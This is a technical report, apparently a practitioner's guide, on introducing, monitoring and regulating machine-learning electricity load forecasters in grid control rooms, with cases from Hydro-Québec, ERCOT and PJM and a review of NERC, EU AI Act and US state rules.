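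The start and end of a job need more storage. Suppose a site drops from 170 MW to 20 MW when a job ends, and its agreement allows 20 MW per minute. Its grid draw must fall over 7.5 minutes, so a battery must absorb up to 150 MW at first and about 9.4 MWh in total. The battery needs about the same energy to cover the next start. Software can handle a start more cheaply by starting processors in groups. An unexpected crash is harder to handle because the site has to keep drawing power after computing stops.

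A ramp limit in MW per minute does not catch the fast swings if the meter averages over a minute, because every one-minute average in the example is 170 MW. Connection agreements therefore need a second limit on swings within a few seconds, and a meter fast enough to check it. NERC is particularly concerned about swings between 5 and 60 Hz near large turbine generators.

Smoothing also does not solve the problem seen in Virginia, because a site with perfectly steady demand can still switch to backup power when the voltage dips. Preventing the switch requires settings that tolerate wider voltage swings, or a battery system that carries the equipment through the dip and then returns it to grid power.

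### The cost of ramp limits

Developers can reasonably object that ramp limits make them pay for batteries, waste electricity or leave expensive processors idle. The burden depends heavily on the kind of limit. Using filler calculations to remove the swing in the example would take 30 MW around the clock, costing about $13 million a year at $50 per MWh. The limit of 20 MW per minute is much less burdensome for planned starts, because each start loses the equivalent of less than four minutes of full operation. That is negligible for a week-long job, but almost 3% of computing time for a site that restarts ten times a day.

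If a large site does not smooth its demand, the grid operator must hold more fast reserve, and all customers usually pay for it. The site is often in a better position than the operator to manage the variation, since it knows when its computing jobs start and can delay them by a few minutes. Accepting ramp-rate or load limits may also let a site connect sooner. NERC notes that if grid upgrades or other equipment are not ready on time, the alternatives may be to delay the connection or restrict how much power the site can draw.

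The Texas experience does not prove that firm rules can protect reliability without slowing development, although Cooper argues that it does. The sites had not yet started operating, and the rules concern ride-through instead of ramps. Cooper also runs ON.energy, a company that sells energy storage.

Cost is a strong argument against imposing one tight limit on every site, particularly where the grid has plenty of batteries, but a weak one against limits that an operator derives from its own fleet and relaxes when customers give notice. An operator could also let a site exceed its limit if the site pays for the extra reserve. The developer could then choose the cheaper of complying or paying, and other customers would not bear the cost.

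## Running the model in the control room

The reserves, ramp checks and site schedules described so far all depend on forecasts that arrive on time and are about as accurate as they were in testing. After a model enters service, its forecasts can become late or less accurate because customers change their habits, vendors update their software and data feeds stop. A control room therefore needs to introduce a new model gradually and be able to remove it quickly.

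### From tested model to daily use

The stages and durations below are recommendations, not regulatory requirements.

| Stage | Role of the new forecast | What to measure | Who decides to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, at least 12 months | None | Error by season and lead time, worst days, late or missing forecasts | Head of operations, on the forecasting team's evidence |
| Limited use, about 3 months | One zone, or a small weight in a blend | The same, plus manual corrections and reserve use | Control-room manager |
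| Full use beside the old model, at least one summer and one winter | Main forecast | Large disagreements and which model was right, alarms, switches to a fallback | Head of operations and a reviewer from outside the team |
| Retirement of the old model | Main forecast | Whether the remaining fallbacks pass the same storm tests | Head of operations |

In shadow running, the new model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. The trial needs to last at least a year because forecast errors differ by season. A trial from January to October, for example, would miss the first cold event of the winter, which is known to be difficult for PJM to forecast.

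Shadow running also reveals failures that don't show up in a backtest, such as a weather file that arrives late. The team should score whatever forecast the control room would have received, including any fallback. Suppose the old model has an average error of 1.85% and never fails. The new model has an average error of 1.80% when it runs, but 2% of its runs fail, and the operator then gets a simple fallback forecast with an average error of 5%. Including the fallbacks, the new model's average error is 0.98 × 1.80 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.86%, slightly worse than the old model's.

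Because nobody acts on a shadow forecast, the trial reveals little about how dispatchers will use it. Giving the model a limited role in operations is a low-risk way to find out. If the new model has a 20% weight in a blend, a 5,000 MW error moves the combined forecast by only 1,000 MW.

Before that stage begins, the operator should name the people who will maintain the model. According to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer team at PJM found that a tree ensemble forecast net interchange, the power PJM exchanges with neighboring grids, exceptionally well for some connections. The team planned to put the model into production, but PJM ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it.

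The head of operations should make the main decisions, since the control room has to deal with bad forecasts and the developers have a stake in the new model. Everyone should agree on the pass marks before each stage starts.

### Hydro-Québec's move to deep learning

Hydro-Québec, Canada's largest electricity producer, has described the most complete public example of a move to neural-network load forecasting. In 2018 its staff trained a simple neural network to forecast load at a single substation and compared it with the existing model, according to the news site Verdict. The results were good enough to start a research project, and after five years of research the company put deep neural networks into production in October 2023.

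Innovations of the World's *Hydro Québec*, a profile written by the company, lists the forecasting and network control unit, the energy trading floor, the distribution business, IT staff and the Quebec research institute Mila among the participants in the work. The traders and the planners of system operations are also the forecast's main users, according to Hydro-Québec's *Bilan annuel 2024*.

The AI forecast is now the main one. It covers the next 36 hours in fine detail and the next 10 to 12 days hour by hour, and a version based on normal weather reaches 42 days ahead. More than two years after the launch, the company was still running its two old models in parallel. These are formulas that combine dozens of functions with hundreds of parameters, which staff adjust regularly. When the old and new forecasts differ widely, someone investigates and can intervene.

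The best-known result of the parallel run came on May 22, 2024, during an early heat wave, when load did not fall as it typically does. The AI model predicted this correctly. The older of the two legacy models forecast the usual decrease, and an operator had to correct it by 1,500 MW. For scale, a one-degree change in Montreal's temperature can change demand by about 100 MW, according to LF Energy (2024), an open-source software foundation.

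LF Energy's summary of a talk by Stéphane Dellacherie of Hydro-Québec reports that deep learning cut human intervention in the forecasting process by 95%. The summary does not say what counts as an intervention, and staff may correct forecasts less often because the forecasts are better or because they have come to trust them.

These accounts come from the utility and its partners. Hydro-Québec joined LF Energy in April 2024, and Verdict's other main source is Sylvain Clermont, lead author of a United Nations task force's case study on the project. May 22 is only one day, and the accounts do not give average errors for the old and new models over the same period. Clermont says that both are fairly accurate on a typical day, but that the traditional model is doing badly more often. Hydro-Québec could allow a fuller comparison by publishing every forecast from each model since October 2023,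 along with the actual load.

Clermont expects the company to drop the old model once it is confident in the new one. A counting rule would be a firmer basis for that decision. Staff can record which forecast was closer on each day that the two differ by more than, say, 1,000 MW. If the old model was closer on none of the last 30 such days, and those days include some in both summer and winter, it is no longer adding much as a check, though it may still be worth keeping as a fallback.

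### ERCOT's upgrade before Winter Storm Elliott

Every change to a working model carries some of the risk of deploying a new one. ERCOT upgraded its main forecasting software on December 6, 2022, 16 days before Winter Storm Elliott reached Texas.

The new version handled holidays differently, and ERCOT's models subtracted the usual holiday reduction in load twice. If normal load were 70,000 MW and a holiday lowered it by 5%, the correct forecast would be 66,500 MW, but applying the reduction twice would give 63,175 MW, which is 3,325 MW too low. In its review of the storm, ERCOT (2023) calls the resulting forecasts for December 23 and 24 "obviously too low". Its staff noticed the problem in the days before the storm and switched to backup models from another vendor.

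The backup forecasts were also too low. ERCOT describes the backup models as less sophisticated than its own, and they could use only one provider's weather forecast, according to S&P Global. ERCOT still considered their forecasts better than the double-counted one.

Itron, which makes the main software, disputes part of this account. Its director of forecasting solutions, Frank Monforte, told S&P Global that the software was not at fault and that ERCOT had chosen other forecasts because it had not had time to test the enhancements thoroughly. A test on past holidays would have revealed the fault, whether it lay in the code or in ERCOT's setup, but a 16-day shadow run in December would not have, because the first major holiday in that period was Christmas itself.

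ERCOT announced four corrective actions. It would buy a new external backup forecast, develop models specifically for extreme cold, buy more weather forecasts, and add holidays and other unusual cases to its upgrade tests. ERCOT (2023) reported progress on the last three in November.

Other operators can turn this experience into a routine for change control:

1. Treat a new software version, weather supplier or set of training data as a new model, however small the change looks.
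2. Run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past days that includes every holiday, both clock changes, the worst storms and some days with missing inputs.
3. Have someone explain every hour in which the two versions differ by more than a set amount, such as 2% of load.
4. Run both versions live until the new one has been through a holiday and a spell of extreme weather.
5. Keep the old version installed, so that staff can return to it within minutes.
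6. Make no optional changes in the weeks before the winter and summer peaks.

The change log is also useful long afterward. After Winter Storm Elliott, PJM adjusted its short-term forecasting to better capture long-term trends in extreme weather. Someone could rerun the older version on data from Winter Storm Fern to see whether the adjustment contributed to the over-forecasts of January 2026.

### Blending several models

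PJM does not rely on a single model. Its forecast is a weighted blend of several, and its operators can adjust the result. The calculation is simple:

blend = Σ weight × model's forecast, with weights that add up to 1

If three models forecast 142,000, 139,000 and 145,000 MW and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 141,700 MW.

Blending models reduces the errors they do not share. Suppose two models each have errors with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW. An equal blend lowers the standard deviation to about 1,730 MW if the correlation between the errors is 0.5, but only to about 1,950 MW if the correlation is 0.9. Models that use the same weather forecast often have correlations close to 0.9, so blending them helps little on a day when that forecast is wrong.

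A blend can also hide a broken model. If a model with a weight of 0.3 is 6,000 MW too low, the blend is only 1,800 MW too low and may look plausible. The software should check each forecast before blending, and operators should be able to see the separate forecasts.

Weights based on recent accuracy adapt to the season, but they can be wrong when the weather changes suddenly. After a mild November, the model that forecasts mild days best has the highest weight. An operator can guard against this by keeping a second set of weights, fitted to past days of extreme weather, and using it when the temperature forecast leaves the normal range.

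### Do manual adjustments help?

ERCOT's handling of Winter Storm Elliott is a strong case for human judgment. Its vice president of system operations told the board that the low forecast did not affect reliability because staff had intentionally prepared for more demand than the models projected (Woodfin, 2023, *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*). Operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which ERCOT declares an emergency.

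Operators also switched to conservative wind and solar forecasts, which output should exceed about 80% of the time, because ERCOT's meteorologists saw a risk that the usual ones would be too high. Solar output on December 22 was lower than even the conservative forecast, but the usual one would have missed by more. For wind, the switch made operators safer but did not improve accuracy, since the conservative forecast was too low and the usual one would have been slightly too high at the evening peak.

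However, there is also evidence that grid operators overestimate demand out of habit. ERCOT told S&P Global that its day-ahead forecast is usually higher than the actual load because it takes a conservative approach. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG said that grid operators typically overestimate demand. The evening adjustments by California's operators are another example.

An adjustment can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the forecast less accurate. Suppose an operator raises 20 forecasts by 800 MW each. Load is 1,500 MW above the original forecast in five cases and matches it in the other 15. As in the earlier example, forecasting too low costs $900 per MW and forecasting too high costs $100 per MW.

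| | Original | Raised by 800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 375 MW | 775 MW |
| Largest under-forecast | 1,500 MW | 700 MW |
| Total cost | $6.75 million | $4.35 million |

The adjustment doubles the average error but cuts the cost by more than a third. A separate reserve of 800 MW would give the same protection without distorting the load forecast.

These cases don't settle whether adjustments improve accuracy in general, because that requires the original and adjusted forecasts for every day, including uneventful ones. An operator can collect this evidence with little effort if the software saves the model's original forecast and anyone who changes it picks a reason from a short list, such as "school closures" or "extra margin". After a year, the team can calculate the error with and without each type of adjustment. Corrections based on information the model lacks will probably do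 better than those based on general unease about the weather, but the log may show otherwise.

Forecast revisions need the same records. Early in the last week of January 2026, PJM predicted a record 148,000 MW for Friday, January 30. By Thursday it expected about 142,000 MW, according to Reuters' *Demand at largest US electric grid hovers near winter record* (2026). The actual peak was 138,500 MW, so the revisions removed about two thirds of the original error. Without a log, nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from new weather data and how much from staff adjustments.

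### Daily monitoring

Models become less accurate as conditions differ more from their training data. The change can be sudden, as in the pandemic, when PJM's weekday peaks were 10.4% lower on average from March to May 2020. Slower changes are harder to handle. Walter and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell when staff should switch to a backup or retrain the model. Operators can make this decision easier by choosing the thresholds beforehand.

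1. **At every run**, the software checks that the forecast is complete, on time and physically plausible.
2. **At every run**, it also compares the main forecast with at least one other model. It raises an alarm if they differ by more than they did in 99% of past runs.
3. **Every morning**, it scores the previous day at each lead time, before and after manual adjustment. A single bad day, such as a peak error above 5%, leads to a review that day.
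4. **Every morning**, it updates the bias, MAPE and coverage over the last 14 days and compares them with fixed thresholds.
5. **Every month**, staff rerun the model with the weather that occurred, to separate weather errors from model errors.

Comparing models is the only one of these accuracy checks that can give a warning before the load occurs. However, two models can agree and both be wrong, as they will if they use the same bad weather forecast.

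The thresholds should come from the tests the model passed before entering service and should stay fixed until the operator approves a new model. PJM's monthly reports plot each month's error against a 25-month moving average, which is useful background but cannot serve as an alarm level because it rises as the model gets worse. Monthly figures also hide sudden failures. Smith and Kimmel give an average hourly error of 1.73% for January 2026, the month of Winter Storm Fern, and a slightly higher 1.76% for February.

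ERCOT publishes a version of the monthly check. It shows the average error of its forecasts 3 hours, 6 hours and a day ahead, alongside the error of its backcasts, which use actual weather. If the forecast error rises while the backcast error stays the same, retraining the load model will probably not help.

Alarms also need people to respond to them. PJM once used anomaly detection on load at individual points of the grid, which visibly picked out disruptions as a storm moved across an area. But staff had no way to act on the results, so PJM dropped the project. Each alarm should have a named responder, a deadline and a first step.

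### A drift alarm, worked through

Suppose load averages 20,000 MW. The model has no bias, and its errors follow a normal curve with an average size of 400 MW, or 2%. Its 90% range is the forecast plus or minus about 825 MW, so load exceeds the range in 5% of hours.

A data center then starts up and draws a constant 300 MW. Nobody has told the forecasters, and the model does not use recent load as an input, so its forecasts are now 300 MW too low on average. The table shows the expected 14-day figures. The alarm levels come from a year of test data, in which the bias stayed within 150 MW in 99% of the 14-day periods.

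| Days since the site started | Bias | MAPE | Hours above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 MW | 2.00% | 5.0% |
| 4 | −86 MW | 2.10% | 7.8% |
| 8 | −171 MW | 2.20% | 10.6% |
| 14 | −300 MW | 2.35% | 14.8% |
| Alarm level | ±150 MW | 3% | 10% |

The bias and coverage alarms both go off on day 8. The MAPE alarm never does, because random errors of 400 MW partly mask a 300 MW error in one direction. The site would have to draw more than 500 MW to push the MAPE above 3%. An operator who watched only MAPE would lose 300 MW of reserve indefinitely.

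On day 8, the person on duty reruns the model for the last two weeks with actual weather. The bias remains, so the weather forecast is not the cause. Breaking the error down by zone shows that all of it comes from one zone, and the local utility confirms that a new site is running there. The team adds 300 MW to that zone's forecast and asks the site for a schedule. It also restarts the 14-day averages, because the eight bad days would otherwise keep the bias alarm on for almost another week.

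Real figures are noisier than these averages, so the alarm might come a few days earlier or later. With a 99% threshold, the bias will also be outside its limits on about four days a year when nothing is wrong. Those days will usually be consecutive because the 14-day periods overlap. This false-alarm rate is tolerable because the first response to an alarm is a half-hour check.

### When to retrain

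Retraining would have been the wrong response to the new data center, because the model would have needed weeks of data to learn the extra 300 MW and might have learned the increase as an effect of the weather in those weeks. Retraining makes sense when customers' behavior has changed broadly, for example because many households have bought heat pumps, or when a season of new data is ready.

How often a model should be retrained depends on how fast the load's behavior changes. ERCOT trains its machine-learning models for large flexible loads, mostly cryptocurrency mines, at the beginning of each day (Butler (2025), *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*). Miners respond to prices and can change their habits within weeks. For a whole region's load, retraining once a month or once a season is usually enough, with a separate correction for recent bias.

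A retrained model is a new version, so it has to go through change control. Daily retraining leaves no time for a manual review, but software can run the essential tests in minutes. The new version replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on both the most recent weeks, which neither version trained on, and the fixed set of storms and holidays.

An alarm should never start retraining automatically. If a faulty meter caused the alarm, the model would learn from its bad readings. Someone has to find the cause first, then mark any bad data so that later versions do not train on it. They should also mark data from real but temporary changes, such as the pandemic months, so that the model does not treat them as a normal spring.

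### The order of fallbacks

When the main forecast fails, operators should not have to decide under pressure what to use instead. An ordered list could look like this:

1. The main model with its normal inputs.
2. The main model with another provider's weather forecast, or with the last good one if it is less than 12 hours old.
3. The old model, or one from an independent vendor.
4. A simple regression on temperature, hour and type of day, running on separate computers.
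5. The load on a similar recent day, shifted to match the latest reliable reading. If load at 1 p.m. is 600 MW above yesterday's, the forecast for 4 p.m. is yesterday's 4 p.m. load plus 600 MW.
6. A figure entered by the shift supervisor.

Each fallback uses fewer inputs than the model before it and is normally less accurate. The operator therefore needs a separate error record for each fallback and must recalculate reserves after a switch. If the main model's 90% range is ±825 MW and the fallback regression's is ±1,800 MW, reserves left unchanged after the switch would fall short far more often than planned.

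ERCOT's backup in 2022 was independent of the main system, as intended, but it had not been built for such cold and depended on one weather provider. Backups should get the same storm tests as the main model. Operators should also use each one for a few hours every month to find any broken connections on a quiet day.

The software can switch down the list automatically when a forecast is missing or impossible. A switch based on an accuracy alarm should need a person's approval, because the model may be right about an unusual day, as Hydro-Québec's was in May 2024. The main model should run without faults for several hours before it is used again, or the forecast could jump back and forth. Every switch should appear on the dispatchers' screens, because an 800 MW step between two runs can look like a real change in load.

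### Missing, frozen and falsified inputs

**Missing weather data** does the most harm when software fills the gap without an alert. If a program replaces a missing July temperature with zero, the model forecasts load for a freezing day. Missing values should stay marked as missing, and the program should switch to another provider or move down the fallback list. The display should also show the age of the weather forecast, because numbers from a feed that has stopped updating still look plausible.

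A frozen meter keeps repeating its last reading. Suppose the meter for an area's total load freezes at 3 p.m. while load is rising by 20 MW per minute. An hour later the reading is 1,200 MW too low, and a model that starts from recent load will forecast too little for the next few hours. The error scores may improve, because the software compares the low forecast with the same frozen reading.

Checking for several identical values in a row catches most of these faults, because the load of a large area normally changes slightly at every reading. To catch the rest, the operator can compare the total of the substation meters with an independent measurement, the sum of generation and net imports. If the two differ by more than usual, the software should stop using the suspect reading until someone has checked it.

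**Deliberate tampering** can affect live inputs, training data or the model itself. Walter and colleagues call the corruption of training data "data poisoning" and warn that it could lead to significant harm. They also point to accounts with weak passwords and no second login step, which could let an attacker degrade a model as well as steal data. The defenses largely overlap with those against ordinary faults:

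- Range checks reject values that are physically impossible or change too fast.
- Independent sources limit the influence of any one feed. If three weather providers forecast 31, 32 and 45°C, the average is 36°C but the median is 32°C.
- Access control restricts who can change inputs, training data, blend weights and model files. Each change needs a second person's approval and leaves a record.
- Protected copies of the raw data and of approved models let staff rebuild a clean version. A digital fingerprint of each approved file shows whether someone has altered it.

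Range checks cannot catch a false value that looks reasonable, so comparing readings with independent sources matters more. The comparison should cover weeks of data as well as single readings, because a small steady difference between two sources can build up into a large bias. The forecasting computers also need the same patching and network separation as other control systems.

PJM holds confidential data that could put the grid at risk if it leaked, so it can use only vendors that demonstrate they can keep the data secure. An operator should confirm this before choosing a vendor's forecast as a fallback, not during an outage.

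### Would operators notice a wrong forecast?

Load forecasting was the most advanced use of AI among the 47 respondents to NERC's 2024 survey on AI in grid operations, but 47% of them, about 22 people, doubted that they would know when a tool was wrong. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of the industry, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the survey gives a rough picture of opinion in one year.

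Another survey from the same year, *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), drew on about 110 experts, 52% of them from system operators and utilities. 63% of the experts considered machine learning important for operating the grid. The analysis stresses that operators need explanations of a model's predictions before they will trust it.

Later evidence is more about adoption than oversight. In February 2025, a Hydro-Québec presentation listed by Argonne National Laboratory (2025) described AI load forecasting as mature enough for everyday operations. That August, ERCOT still presented machine learning as decision support, which gives operators recommendations and leaves the decisions to them. No later survey appears to have repeated NERC's question about noticing errors.

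A control room can use a drill to test whether its operators catch a bad forecast. The trainer loads a past day into the simulator, replaces the forecast with a faulty one, such as a Christmas forecast with the holiday reduction applied twice, and records how long the shift takes to notice and which fallback it chooses. If the shift notices the error only once actual load differs from the forecast, the alarm thresholds are too loose or the screens do not show the other models' forecasts clearly enough.

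## What regulators require and what evidence to keep

Auditors can also use the scores, logs and drills of a well-run control room. In North America, the rules they check come mostly from NERC, whose reliability standards become mandatory once FERC approves them. NERC certifies balancing authorities and requires their system operators to hold its certificate, but it does not certify forecasting models.

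### Where NERC's standards set a number

| Standard | Subject | Number that NERC sets |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-002-5 | Plans for the next day and for extreme cold | None |
| TOP-003-7 | Data that operators collect from other companies | None |
| TOP-010-1(i) | Quality of live data and analysis | None |
| BAL-001-2 | Balance in normal operation | Control score of at least 100% over 12 months, and at most 30 minutes in a row beyond the limit on area control error |
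| BAL-002-3 | Recovery after a sudden loss of supply | 15 minutes |
| BAL-005-1 | Calculation of area control error | 99.5% availability |
| BAL-007-1.1 | Energy supply over the coming days and weeks | None |

None of these numbers measures forecast accuracy. The planning standards come closest to forecasting, but they regulate the process. NERC's *Operations Planning* (TOP-002-5) requires a balancing authority to have a next-day plan that covers expected demand, generator schedules, trades with neighbors and reserves. For extreme cold, it also requires written methods for identifying the cold period, setting a reserve margin from generators' past performance in such weather, and producing an hourly forecast for five days. The forecast could come from a neural network or a spreadsheet. A balancing authority whose five-day forecast turns out 10% too low has still complied if it had a method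 and followed it.

TOP-003-7 took effect on October 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). In the wording that FERC reproduces, the standard lets an operator specify the data it needs from others and set deadlines, a way to correct errors, and criteria for accuracy and availability. A forecasting team can use it to demand better load readings, but only from the companies the standard covers. NERC's *Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection* lists generators, transmission companies and local distribution utilities, but not data centers. One of the proposed standards for computing loads would close that gap (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*).

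TOP-010-1(i) requires procedures for judging the quality of real-time data, warning operators when it is poor, and fixing it. A frozen load meter is therefore a compliance problem as well as a forecasting one. The standard covers only real-time data and analysis, so it does not apply to a weather forecast that stopped updating yesterday.

MOD-031, a NERC standard on long-range demand data, lets planners ask utilities how last year's peak forecast compared with the actual peak. NERC had a project to revise the standard, but its Standards Committee halted it in August 2026 along with 11 other low- or medium-priority projects, Mali reports. The committee intends to reconsider them under a new process.

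### How a poor forecast can pass the balancing standards

The balancing standards judge results. FERC describes the purpose of BAL-001-2 as keeping the grid's frequency within narrow bounds. Its yearly score, called CPS1, is:

CPS1 = 100% × (2 − average of [ACE ÷ (−10 × B)] × frequency deviation ÷ ε²)

ACE is the area control error and B the frequency bias from the first section. The deviation is actual minus scheduled frequency, and ε is a constant, 0.018 Hz in the eastern grid. A shortage lowers the score when the frequency is low but raises it when the frequency is high, because the shortage helps bring the frequency down.

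Suppose an authority with about 20,000 MW of load has a bias of −200 MW per 0.1 Hz. Its forecast was too low and its reserves cover only part of the error, so it is 400 MW short while the frequency is 59.99 Hz. The bracket is −400 ÷ 2,000 = −0.2 Hz. Multiplying this by the frequency deviation of −0.01 Hz and dividing by 0.000324 gives about 6.2, so the score for that minute is about −420%. If the authority scores this low for a total of 44 hours a year and averages 160% the rest of the time, its yearly score is 157%, still far above the pass mark of 100%.

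The second test, which FERC approved in 2015, limits ACE minute by minute, and the limit tightens as the frequency moves away from 60 Hz. At 59.99 Hz, this authority may be up to 583 MW short indefinitely. At 59.98 Hz, the limit is 292 MW, and an authority that exceeds it has 30 minutes to return within it. NERC intends the test to catch only errors that endanger the frequency. A forecast can deteriorate for months without causing the authority to fail either test, particularly if the operator holds plenty of reserve.

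BAL-002-3 requires an authority to restore its ACE within 15 minutes of a large, sudden loss of supply, and to hold enough contingency reserve for its most severe single loss. Neither a load that rises above forecast nor a sudden loss of load, like the one in Virginia in July 2026, counts as such an event.

Under BAL-005-1, NERC requires the systems that calculate ACE to be available for 99.5% of the year, which allows about 44 hours of downtime. NERC has no equivalent requirement for the forecasting system, which could be down for a week without breaking its rules if the operator had another way to plan.

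### The new rule on near-term energy assessments

BAL-007 is the first NERC standard to require balancing authorities to test their plans against demand higher than forecast, over a period longer than the next day. FERC approved it in February 2025. A corrected version, BAL-007-1.1, changes only capitalization, according to *Summary of Proposed Errata to Reliability Standard BAL-007-1* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Enforcement begins on April 1, 2027, according to ReliabilityFirst, so no US balancing authority has to comply yet.

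The standard concerns energy as well as capacity. A grid may have enough generators for Tuesday's peak but too little gas or stored water to run them until Saturday. An assessment starts within two days of the operating day and covers five days to six weeks, under the definition in NERC's *Near-term Energy Reliability Assessments* (2024). The adopted text, NERC's *Near-term Energy Reliability Assessments*, requires each authority to:

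1. Write down a process that accounts for forecast or assumed demand, generators' limits and fuel, trades with neighbors, and transmission constraints.
2. Define a base scenario and stressed ones, including higher demand than forecast, a loss of energy supply and a loss of fuel supply.
3. Carry out the assessments, and act on an operating plan when they predict an emergency at level 2 or 3.
4. Review the process, scenarios and plan at least every 24 months and send them to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider region.

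NERC doesn't specify how much higher the stressed demand should be, so an authority could comply by adding 1% to its forecast. A better choice would be to base the increase on its own past forecast errors at the relevant lead time, since errors a week ahead are often more than twice those a day ahead. The relevant error is in total energy over the period. For an authority with an average load of 20,000 MW, a forecast that is 4% too low for five days underestimates demand by 96,000 MWh, the output of an 800 MW plant running around the clock for those five days.

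The duty in the third step depends on the forecast itself, so an authority whose model forecasts too low may not have to act. Read literally, the standard also triggers the plan when an emergency appears only in a stressed scenario, which gives authorities a reason to choose mild scenarios. The reliability coordinator receives the scenarios but cannot approve or reject them under this standard. FERC estimates that reviews and record-keeping will take each of the 97 authorities 24 hours a year, but validating a forecasting model would take far longer.

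### Does the EU AI Act cover a load forecaster?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software itself and classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of electricity supply. A neural network or tree ensemble that forecasts load meets the Act's definition of an AI system, so it is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component.

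The case for including load forecasting rests on the Act's general definition, which covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A low forecast can lead operators to start too few generators and then disconnect homes in freezing weather. Five-minute dispatch uses the forecast automatically, so there may be no time to correct it.

**The case against** treating a load forecaster as a safety component rests on the Act's preamble. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect physical integrity or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls. A load forecaster is nearly the opposite, because the grid needs a forecast every day and the forecast affects safety only indirectly, through operators, reserves and relays. Even a system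 on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares for a decision that people make. Its provider must then document that assessment.

The argument against is stronger for an ordinary day-ahead forecast that staff review, much weaker for a model that sets reserve requirements automatically, and weakest for one that sends commands to generators or determines when to disconnect customers. Preambles guide interpretation but do not bind the courts. The duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to settle the question.

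If a forecaster does qualify, these are the main duties:

| Duty | What it would mean for a load forecaster |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Storm tests, and a plan for each known weakness |
| Control data quality | Training data that cover extreme weather, with outages corrected |
| Keep technical documentation for ten years | Design, tests and versions |
| Record events automatically | Logs of inputs, forecasts and switches to a fallback, which the user keeps for at least six months |
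| Allow human oversight | Dispatchers can override the forecast and know the risk of relying on it too much |
| Declare accuracy | Error measures in the instructions for use |
| Monitor in service and report serious incidents | A report within two days if the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the grid |

The duties fall mainly on the provider. A grid operator that builds a model and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the user. Providers of electricity systems assess their own compliance, so even under the high-risk rules, no outside body has to approve the model.

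These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that year moved the date for this category to December 2, 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. An operator that expects to replace its forecaster in 2028 should therefore write the documentation while it develops the new model, because reconstructing training data and test results afterward is much harder.

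### British and American guidance

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in 2025. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it asks companies to name people who are accountable for AI, match their controls to the risk, make sure staff can intervene, and aim for safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability. Existing licenses and laws apply whether or not a company uses AI, so an operator cannot blame its model for a breach.

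Ofgem also runs an AI Regulation Lab, in which companies discuss planned uses of AI with its staff and independent experts. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026) summarizes a session on using generative AI for old asset records. The published findings can help an operator decide what questions to ask, but the operator should not cite them as approval, because Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025) states that they are neither compliance advice nor the regulator's position.

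*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued in December 2025, is the main US federal guidance on AI in industrial control systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it with Australian, British and other partners. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. It advises owners to understand AI's particular risks, such as drift and staff losing their skills, and to use AI only where its benefits outweigh them. It also recommends setting up governance and testing, and keeping people in charge with a safe way to fall back.

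For a forecaster, the most practical part is the direction of data flow. The control network can send load readings to the forecasting computers and receive forecasts back as plain numbers through a checked channel. An attacker who takes over the forecasting system can then send a false forecast but cannot operate a breaker.

On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures. The order opened an inquiry and reached no findings about particular utilities, although the headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls it an audit. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission is concerned that utilities increasingly rely on AI for basic daily tasks while the systems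 remain prone to errors, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

The commission's definition of an AI system includes machines that make predictions, so load forecasters belong in the inventory. The commission plans to compare the procedures with "commonly accepted" governance frameworks. The best known in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Utilities will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Repeated reports would let the commission see when a utility replaces a load forecaster.

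Arizona opened a broader inquiry in March 2026 with a different emphasis. Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) presents AI mainly as a way to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. A California bill would go further than either state. As introduced in February 2026, California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) would require utilities to let qualified staff override automated decisions and to have a licensed engineer oversee any that count as engineering decisions.

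### Records that let someone reconstruct a forecast

An expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities would be unable to trace which information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why. This is one person's opinion about all utility AI, including tools that read documents. Load forecasts are easier to reconstruct because their inputs and outputs are numbers, but only if someone saved those numbers before later values replaced them.

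For each run, the operator should save:

- the time the forecast was due and the time it went out
- the version of the model, with a digital fingerprint of its file
- every input as the model received it, with its arrival time and any gap that software filled
- each model's own forecast, the blend weights and the quantiles
- any manual change, who made it and why
- the reserve requirement that followed
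- alarms and switches to a fallback

Saving a model's weather inputs takes little storage. A model that reads seven weather variables at 100 locations for 168 hours uses 117,600 values, or slightly less than 1 MB. Saving all of them every 15 minutes takes about 33 GB a year, and most runs could instead save a reference to an unchanged weather file.

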